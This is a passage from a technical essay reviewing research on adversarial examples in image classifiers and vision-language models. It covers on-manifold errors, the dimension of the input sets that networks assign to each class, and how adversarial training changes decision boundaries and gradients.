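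Kindermans and Staats also tried drawings of 120 by 120 pixels, which quadruples the number of pixels but leaves the set of possible curves unchanged. The most effective latent attack reduced accuracy only to 98.62 per cent, while pixel attacks became more effective. With noise training and a perturbation twice as large, which keeps the change per pixel the same, accuracy was 88.52 per cent, compared with 92.84 for the smaller drawings. So the extra pixels made the network more fragile off the manifold but not on it. Crossings are also easier to see in sharper pictures, which may account for some of the improvement on the manifold.

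The amount of training data matters as well. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) varied the number of training examples and the number of dimensions in a very simple task. Every coordinate of a point was between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so any single coordinate identified the class. Until the training set passed a critical size, a search that stayed within these ranges found an error near almost every correctly classified point, even though the networks were more than 99 per cent accurate. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised that critical size almost a hundredfold, and with 500 dimensions ten million examples were not enough.

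Around the critical size, the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. Madan and colleagues took a setting in which training had produced a robust network, then changed either the data or the starting weights. The search succeeded for 8 per cent of points with newly sampled data and 99 per cent with new starting weights. Leftover starting weights are one explanation for off-manifold fragility, but here the starting weights also affected on-manifold errors, in a task with no unused directions. Two networks with the same data and nearly perfect scores can therefore have learned quite different rules.

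These results fit both of the main studies. The curves network had 66 million examples of something with fewer than 200 dimensions. The quadratic network made errors when it was trained on a million examples in 500 dimensions, but not when it had unlimited examples. More data doesn't always eliminate errors, though, because the network with two hidden layers still made them after training on 50 million points.

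The third difference is whether the classes touch. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so no point is borderline and every error is a plain mistake. But a curve that nearly touches itself differs only slightly from one that crosses itself, so a network that misplaces the boundary very slightly will make excusable errors there. This affects how serious the errors look more than how many there are. Kindermans and Staats note that Stutz and colleagues also treated classes as separate, although even in MNIST some 1s and 7s are indistinguishable.

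Classifying photographs probably falls somewhere between the two tasks. If the manifold of photographs has roughly a few dozen dimensions, as estimated, it is more like the manifold of the curves than that of the spheres. But the curves network had about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet provides, and it only had to distinguish two classes. So we should expect classifiers of photographs to make more on-manifold errors than the curves network did, and not only on borderline cases.

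### Moving the camera and the lights

Madan and colleagues also tested pictures of objects rendered from three-dimensional models. There were 11 kinds of object, and a program chose the camera position and lighting at random. Every object had the same plain surface and background, so the networks could not rely on colour, texture or setting. The researchers then started from correctly classified pictures and searched for a small change to the camera or lights that caused an error, staying within the range used in training.

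| Network | Accuracy on random pictures | Camera search finds an error | Average camera change | Lighting search finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.3% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.2% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.8% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.2% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.3% | 51% |
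| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.3% | 65% |

The average camera change is a percentage of the full range of camera settings. The last three networks are transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with one another.

The camera has only ten settings, so errors can be close to most images even when the manifold has few dimensions. The networks were already wrong on 18 to 42 per cent of random pictures, and the less accurate networks were generally easier to fool by moving the camera. This matches the link that Stutz and colleagues found between on-manifold errors and ordinary test errors. The camera result is less informative about highly accurate classifiers.

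The errors were scattered over the whole range of camera positions and lighting, with no clear pattern, whereas people have trouble with particular views, such as upside-down objects. Scattered errors suggest that a network's concept of an object has an irregular boundary, but they don't identify any feature that the network wrongly relies on.

Madan and colleagues take their results as support for the theory that, in high dimensions, most data lie close to the true boundary between classes. The rendered objects are weak evidence for this because, as the researchers acknowledge, the true boundary between two kinds of object is hard to define.

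Madan and colleagues also tested ImageNet photographs, using a network that generates a view of the same scene from a slightly different position. Small shifts in position caused both a ResNet18 and CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text, to misclassify images. But the generated views are sometimes blurry, and the team says it cannot be sure that they are natural images.

Photographing a real version of the altered scene would remove this doubt. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from single photographs and searches for three-dimensional changes to objects that mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It then reproduces those changes in the physical world. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) also finds errors in vision-language models, by changing the lighting. It searches the latent space of a model that reconstructs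 how light falls on a scene, instead of changing pixels directly.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) found that people were excellent at recognising objects in odd positions, while nearly all the networks and vision-language models tested were unreliable. The exception was Google's Gemini 1.5, which did very well, so this weakness is avoidable. When people saw the pictures only briefly, they did no better than the networks, but they made different mistakes. The networks' errors on these pictures are real errors when judged by the answers people give with more time.

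### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can find out which feature a classifier relies on by changing something in a picture that shouldn't matter and leaving the rest alone. In *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), one model captions a photograph, a language model changes one detail of the caption, and a diffusion model edits the photograph to match. The researchers applied this method to 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers were known to depend on context.

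The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 79.9 to 74.0 per cent on the edited images. It did not fall when the diffusion model reproduced the original photographs unedited, so the drop was not caused by a trace that the model leaves in every picture. But 15 people checked the edited images and found the original label still plausible for only 95 per cent of them. Wrong labels could therefore account for up to 4 of the 5.9 percentage points lost.

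The patterns within classes are more convincing, and they give the most specific information of any on-manifold errors so far about what a classifier has learned. ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same scene with schnauzers. A dog sled can be pulled by any breed, so the network's concept includes something that the human concept leaves out. The network's confidence in "howler monkey" also depended on the colour of the background, and changing the background had the largest effect of all the edits.

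A search can also start from the classifier and find the irrelevant feature automatically. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) changes photographs as little as possible to make the classifier give a chosen answer. For "bee", it sometimes produced flowers with no bee, and for "tiger cat" it produced the face of a tiger. As Freiesleben points out, such a search solves the same optimisation problem as an adversarial attack, but its result counts as an adversarial example only if the new answer is wrong. The flowers labelled "bee" meet this condition because they contain no bee.

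*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a diffusion model to generate pictures on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. When the two were CLIP and a network trained on ImageNet, CLIP mistook waffles for a "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table for a "wooden spoon". CLIP apparently responds to the separate words in a class name instead of the object the name describes. The researchers then found ordinary photographs of waffles and of spoons on wooden tables, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them, so the evidence for these errors does not depend on whether the generated pictures are natural.

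*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), by the same researchers, does this on a large scale for vision-language models. They generated pictures for which a model answers "yes" when asked whether an object is present, while a separate object detector finds none. They then searched billions of web images for similar real ones and kept the groups that repeatedly caused this error. For 380 kinds of object and three models, they found more than 19,000 groups, containing 950,000 images.

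Many of the errors involve things that often appear together. For example, one model labelled images of empty mountainsides as a ptarmigan, a mountain bird. Other errors are harder to explain, such as labelling pictures of beads as a leopard or cartoons of frogs as a dam. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 5.2 per cent of the images did contain the object and 7.8 per cent were ambiguous, so most of the errors are genuine.

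On-manifold errors may not all reveal a fixed concept. When Augustin and colleagues asked one of the models, PaliGemma, about the same images in wording close to that of its training questions, it answered "yes" only 31 per cent of the time. Its errors were therefore partly due to how it handled the question rather than what it had learned about leopards or dams.

*Causal-HalBench* (2025) tests the influence of co-occurring objects more directly, by editing images to break up the usual combinations and measuring how vision-language models' answers change. This kind of test depends on the quality of the editing, and image generators have learned from similar pictures. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 88.9 per cent of the generated images with an unusual colour were usable, but only 36.4 per cent of those with an unusual number of things.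 The paper suggests that generators tend to favour familiar arrangements, though some of the rejected images were just ambiguous or of poor quality. If generators do favour familiar arrangements, they may fail to produce exactly the pictures that would expose a classifier's reliance on them.

Researchers can check whether a method finds the right feature by planting a misleading one in the training data. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses training sets in which blond hair goes with one sex 98 per cent of the time, or in which the hospital that supplied a tissue image always predicts whether it shows a tumour. The test images are balanced, so a classifier that has learned the planted feature does badly on them.

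Several rules can fit the same training set and still disagree about an on-manifold image. If every tumour image in the training set came from one hospital and every healthy image from another, "shows a tumour" and "comes from the first hospital" would fit the labels equally well. A classifier that learned the second rule would call a tumour image from the second hospital healthy, even though the image is natural.

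## How far does a learned class extend off the manifold, and does robust training change that?

Two rules that fit the same training set can disagree about natural images, and they can disagree far more about other inputs. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much of the input cube a trained network confidently assigns to one class. They found that for almost any starting image and any class, an ordinary network confidently assigns some nearby input to that class. In adversarially trained networks, such inputs are much further away. Whether this means ordinary networks have learned the wrong concepts depends on what the measurements capture.

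### Sampling everything a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues sampled each class's perceptual manifold because it contains too many images to list. They started each sample from uniform noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then took gradient steps, as in PGD but with no limit on the total change to the image, until the probability of the class exceeded 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times and estimated the dimension of the resulting set of points in two ways.

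The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the cloud along its perpendicular main axes:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio is k if the cloud varies equally in k directions and not at all in the others. Directions with weak variation add little to the ratio. For example, a cloud with a variance of 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in the other 3,062 has a ratio of only about 17, although it extends in all 3,072 directions.

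The second estimate compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first for a fraction μ⁻ᵈ of points. The second distance is more than 1 per cent longer for 82 per cent of points in 20 dimensions, but for only 0.7 per cent in 500. Accurate estimates need a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, so the high estimates of d are lower bounds.

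| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, natural images | Participation ratio, network's class | Neighbour estimate, natural images | Neighbour estimate, network's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
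| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 | about 24 | about 150 |

Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They call this exponential misalignment.

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the experiment used the similarity between an image and a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom". A prompt of random letters gave a set of images with the same dimension as the sets for real prompts, and samples from both kinds of set looked like noise.

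However, the similarity had to reach 0.6, while ordinary photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple prompt and white noise scores about 0.25. CLIP's perceptual manifold for "an image of a cat" therefore leaves out typical photographs of cats and contains only images that match the prompt far better than any normal picture does, which is a strange way to define what CLIP has learned about cats.

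### What does the starting noise contribute?

Each of these sets has the full dimension of the input space, however robust the network is. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if an image has a probability of 0.95, all images close enough to it, in every direction, have probabilities above 0.9. The participation ratio of 250 therefore describes how unevenly the samples spread, not the set's dimension.

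The samples also begin as noise, which spreads evenly in all directions. At CIFAR-10's size, a million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because of chance correlations in a finite sample. The standard network's value is almost the same, at about 3,060. At ImageNet's size, a million noise images would give about 130,800, and Salvatore and colleagues report over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50, using a threshold of 0.8.

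So for standard networks the participation ratio mostly describes the starting points, because the search moves each noise image so little that the resulting cloud of images keeps the shape of the noise. This would also explain why a meaningless prompt scores as high as a real one. The result does show that nearly any noise image is a short step from images that a standard network confidently assigns to each class. It doesn't show that each class fills most of the cube, which is impossible for ten classes because no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two of them.

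The fixed threshold is also a problem because robust networks are generally less confident. On CIFAR-10 photographs that they classify correctly, they typically give the correct class a probability of 60 to 70 per cent, compared with 95 per cent or more for standard networks. At a threshold of 0.9, a robust network's perceptual manifold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs of the class.

A network's confidence can change while its answers stay the same. Suppose a ten-class network gives one class a score 3 higher than each of the other nine. The usual conversion to probabilities gives that class 0.69. Doubling all the network's scores raises this to 0.98, but every image keeps its label, and every attack that changes a label works as before. Yet the perceptual manifold, measured at a fixed confidence threshold, has grown. Setting each network's threshold at its usual confidence on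 natural photographs would remove this effect from a comparison.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric reason why a high-dimensional class should make a network fragile. They model a perceptual manifold as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. In each coordinate, the difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6. The ellipsoid cannot reduce the distance in the D − d directions perpendicular to it, so the expected squared distance from a random point is about

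(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The second term is zero if R exceeds √(d/6).

With D = 3,072 and d = 10, the squared distance is about 510. For a large ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, the paper gives a squared distance of about 50. But the first term vanishes for every full-dimensional shape, and the rest depends only on size. A typical random point is still a distance of about 21 from a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 1.7. The short distance in the model comes from having both many dimensions and large radii.

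Even the large ellipsoid is at a distance of about 7 (a squared distance of 50), while an attack limited to 8/255 per coordinate can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7. The model makes it plausible that bigger classes are closer, but it doesn't predict adversarial examples at the distances where attacks find them.

The evidence from real networks is stronger. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0 to over 70 per cent, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds by both estimates. As robustness increased, the squared distance from the starting noise to the sampled image rose from near zero to about 600. Nobody had trained the networks to lower these dimensions, and ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

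The same search produces both the dimension and the distance, though Salvatore and colleagues treat them as two confirmed predictions. If the search barely changes the noise, the participation ratio has to be high. If it makes large changes along relatively few directions, those changes outweigh the noise and the ratio falls. A network whose probabilities change slowly needs large changes to reach a probability of 0.9, so part of the trend could come from lower confidence.

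They also started the search from natural images of other classes, to check whether distances from noise are informative about photographs. For the class "truck", these distances were consistently a little shorter than those from noise but closely tracked them. This addresses the concern that noise is a special starting point, but only for distance, because they did not estimate the dimension again from these samples.

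The remaining failures of robust networks probably have little to do with the nearness of another class's perceptual manifold, which leaves a gap in the explanation. In the most robust networks, the search moved natural images almost as far as it moved noise, and more than ten times as far as an attack may move them. Yet attacks still fool these networks on more than a quarter of test images. An attack can succeed over a shorter distance than the search, because it only has to make a wrong class the most probable one, not raise its probability to 0.9. The search may also take a longer route than necessary.

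### Does a large class mean a wrong concept?

Salvatore and colleagues infer misalignment from dimension by comparing two different kinds of set. They sampled everything that gets the label from a network, including static, but used only natural photographs of the class for people. People also call a cat photograph with faint noise a cat, whatever the pattern of the noise. The set of images that people accept as cats therefore extends a little way in every direction and has full dimension too.

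This does not make the participation ratios equal. Adding noise at the level of a typical attack would leave the natural images' ratio close to 10. Noise with as much total variance as the photographs would raise it to about 40, and four times that variance would raise it to about 230, close to the value for the most robust networks. Whether people could still recognise cats in 32 by 32 pixel images under that much noise is an open question. A fair comparison would sample the human class the same way as the networks' classes, by changing static only until viewers see a cat. Gaziv's pictures made from noise, in which people often reported seeing the intended animal, are a step towards this.

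A learned class can have high dimension without being wrong. One example is a classifier that labels an image "bright" if its average pixel value exceeds 0.5. Changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate cannot flip its answer for any image whose average is further than 8/255 from the threshold, and its rule is close to what people mean by a bright picture. Yet the set of bright images is half the cube, and a search from noise would give a participation ratio close to 3,072, while a set of bright natural photographs would have a far lower one. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that robustness is impossible unless the dimensions of the machine's class and the human class match. The brightness classifier is a counterexample to that general claim, though the claim may be true of classes such as "cat" or "truck".

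The sample images are more direct evidence about concepts than the dimensions are. Samples from standard networks look like static, so the networks' confident labels for them are wrong by human judgement. In one of the most robust networks, the samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognisable, and these classes had low participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent produced nothing recognisable, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

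Even the robust networks' samples differ systematically from photographs. In natural images, broad patterns are much stronger than fine detail. Standard networks' samples have equal strength at every scale, as white noise does, and robust networks' samples fall in between. The robust samples' main directions of variation match those of natural images only slightly better than chance. A robust network's class "horse" therefore includes pictures that people recognise as horses but that vary in ways photographs of horses do not.

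### The boundary around a photograph

Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem of starting from noise by measuring distances to the boundary from natural images. They stopped looking after 50 perpendicular directions for each CIFAR-10 image, so there may be many more. On MNIST, they found fewer than 30 for most images.

The table compares the accuracy of their standard and adversarially trained networks after moving images a given distance in the nearest adversarial direction and in the tenth nearest.

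| Length of change | Standard, nearest | Standard, tenth | Robust, nearest | Robust, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

The robust network was trained on perturbations of length 0.5. At that length, each of the first ten directions fools the standard network on every image, while the tenth direction fools the robust network on only about 4 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. At length 2, even the tenth direction usually fools the robust network. Adversarial training has moved the boundary roughly eight times as far from the image in the nearest direction, but the boundary is still close to the image.

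The flattening from adversarial training was clearer in the directions the attack had found than in random directions. The robust network's perturbations also looked more meaningful. For instance, turning a ship into a car required changes that resembled wheels.

Robust training did not make the arrangement of classes around an image more human, however. After training, a wider and more even mixture of classes surrounded the images of eight of the ten classes, which Paiton and colleagues interpret as a weaker link between closeness and meaning. A more human arrangement might place mostly dogs and other animals near a cat. In a larger network, the mixture became more even for only six of the ten classes.

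### How robust are the best networks?

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026, the network with the best verified result for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit was 73.71 per cent accurate under attack and 93.68 per cent accurate on unaltered images. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. Another network scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack but only 73.10 per cent under an attack adapted to its design. Under attack, the accuracy of the leaderboard's standard network falls from 94.78 per cent to 0.

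On CIFAR-100, the best network on RobustBench was only 42.66 per cent accurate under attack. For ImageNet, researchers usually halve the perturbation limit to 4/255. Reznik and colleagues compared four networks with people, and the most robust of the four was 62.3 per cent accurate under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 photographs.

Robust networks are usually somewhat less accurate than standard ones on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with standard networks of the same or similar design. The robust networks' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages are approximate because about half the designs had no exact match.

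The leading CIFAR-10 network has nearly closed this gap, trailing the leaderboard's standard network by 1.1 points. Like classifiers A and B in the three-coordinate world, the two networks perform about equally well on natural images but very differently just off the manifold. Their similar accuracy does not establish that they rely on the same features.

### Deeper dimples or different features?

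Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training mainly changes the surroundings of the manifold. Suppose an ordinarily trained classifier's boundary lies a distance ε from each training image, and the attack moves the image 2ε off the manifold, to the far side of the boundary. Adversarial training gives this shifted image its original label, so the boundary must now pass beyond it. The clinging phase hardly changes, but the dimples become deeper.

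They contrast this with the account based on robust and non-robust features, which holds that adversarial training makes the network learn something essentially different. If an attacker can reverse a faint pattern, the pattern stops predicting the label during training, so the network has to rely on features that survive the attack. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as generally complementary, but they disagree with the features account about whether adversarial training changes what the network learns in this way.

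The earlier formula for a network's score, h + s·z, makes the disagreement more precise. If adversarial training only deepens the dimples, it lowers the steepness s and leaves h, the score on the sheet of natural images, roughly unchanged, but if it changes the features the network uses for natural images, h changes too.

The flatter boundary that Paiton and colleagues found is evidence that h changes. The boundary lies at height −h/s, so lowering s alone would make every bump taller and more sharply curved. For the boundary to flatten, h presumably has to vary more smoothly across the sheet, which means the network loses some fine distinctions between natural images. This evidence is indirect because Paiton et al. did not separate directions along the manifold from directions off it.

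Robust training usually lowers accuracy on natural images, so it also changes the network's answers there. Both sides can explain this loss. Shamir and colleagues expect deeper dimples in the decision boundary to miss small clusters of examples. On the features account, the network loses information that predicted the class.

Salvatore's results are harder to reconcile with Shamir's claim that adversarial training only lightly affects the boundary as a whole. Robust networks behave differently even on images of static, which are far outside the range of the perturbations used in training. But a general reduction in the steepness of the scores could also cause this, since the same weights determine the scores near the manifold and far from it.

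### Gradients that look like something

The gradient of a standard network's score with respect to the pixels looks like noise, but for a robust network it often highlights recognisable parts of the object. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) recount in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that Tsipras and colleagues first noticed the effect, and that Santurkar and colleagues then generated images by following a robust classifier's gradient step by step. Later work found the effect in networks trained with random noise instead of attacks. Ganz and colleagues showed that, conversely, training a network to have perceptually aligned gradients can make it more robust.

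Lowering s can produce meaningful gradients on its own, so meaningful gradients after robust training don't show that the network has learned human features. Suppose h has a slope of 2 along the sheet. If s is 20, only 1 per cent of the gradient's squared length lies along the sheet, and the rest looks like noise. If s falls to 1, the share rises to 80 per cent, although h has not changed. Shamir and colleagues argue that a standard network's gradient already has a meaningful part, hidden by a much larger meaningless part. This fits their finding that attacks confined to an autoencoder's manifold make meaningful changes even in standard networks.

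Srinivas and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They call a network off-manifold robust if the off-manifold part of a small random perturbation causes only a small share of the expected squared change in the output. For tiny perturbations, the output changes by the gradient times the perturbation, so this share equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. A network is therefore off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. The theorem does not explain why training produces this property.

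They attribute this to the training objective. One way to make a network robust is to penalize the squared length of its gradient, which is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part makes it harder to fit the labels, because the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Reducing the off-manifold part doesn't affect the fit if the data never leave the manifold. In the two-coordinate classifier x1 + 100·x2, such a penalty would remove the weight on x2 first.

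They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with a gradient penalty, random noise or adversarial training, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to find the on-manifold and off-manifold directions. With weak robust training, the networks were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it. As the strength increased, off-manifold sensitivity at first fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. At higher strengths, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

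The first stage is what Shamir and colleagues would predict, since training mainly changes how the network behaves off the manifold, while the second clearly changes how it treats natural images. The answer to the dispute may therefore depend on how strong the training is. However, an autoencoder keeps the directions in which images vary a lot, so a faint pattern that predicts the class, such as x2 in the example with two normal distributions, would count as off-manifold. Off-manifold sensitivity could then fall partly because the network drops useful but fragile features. Overall on-manifold sensitivity could also stay constant while the network exchanges one feature for another.

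In a smaller experiment that does control the features, Srinivas and colleagues added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST digits, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the robust network was much less sensitive still. Robust training thus strengthened an existing bias toward the digit. It did not have to correct reliance on a misleading feature, because the letter never predicted the digit.

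To measure how meaningful the gradients were, the researchers compared them with the directions in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more typical of the data. The similarity rose with stronger robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined, so more robustness does not always bring a network closer to the structure of natural images. The researchers scored similarity with another neural network, which earlier work had found to match human perception well, rather than collecting new human ratings.

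A classifier can have meaningful gradients and generate meaningful images yet still differ greatly from people. Reznik and colleagues point out that such images can affect people even if the classifier and human perception correspond only in part. They describe earlier experiments in which Golan and colleagues made pictures that two networks classified differently. When only one network was robust, people's judgments tended to match that network's. When both were robust, people often could not recognise the pictures.

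Reznik's networks also gave mixed results. They performed at chance on pictures made to separate the tested network from another robust one, but each did better than chance on pictures made to separate two other networks. Robust networks therefore share something with human vision, but a search that targets any one of them can still find where its boundary differs from the human one.
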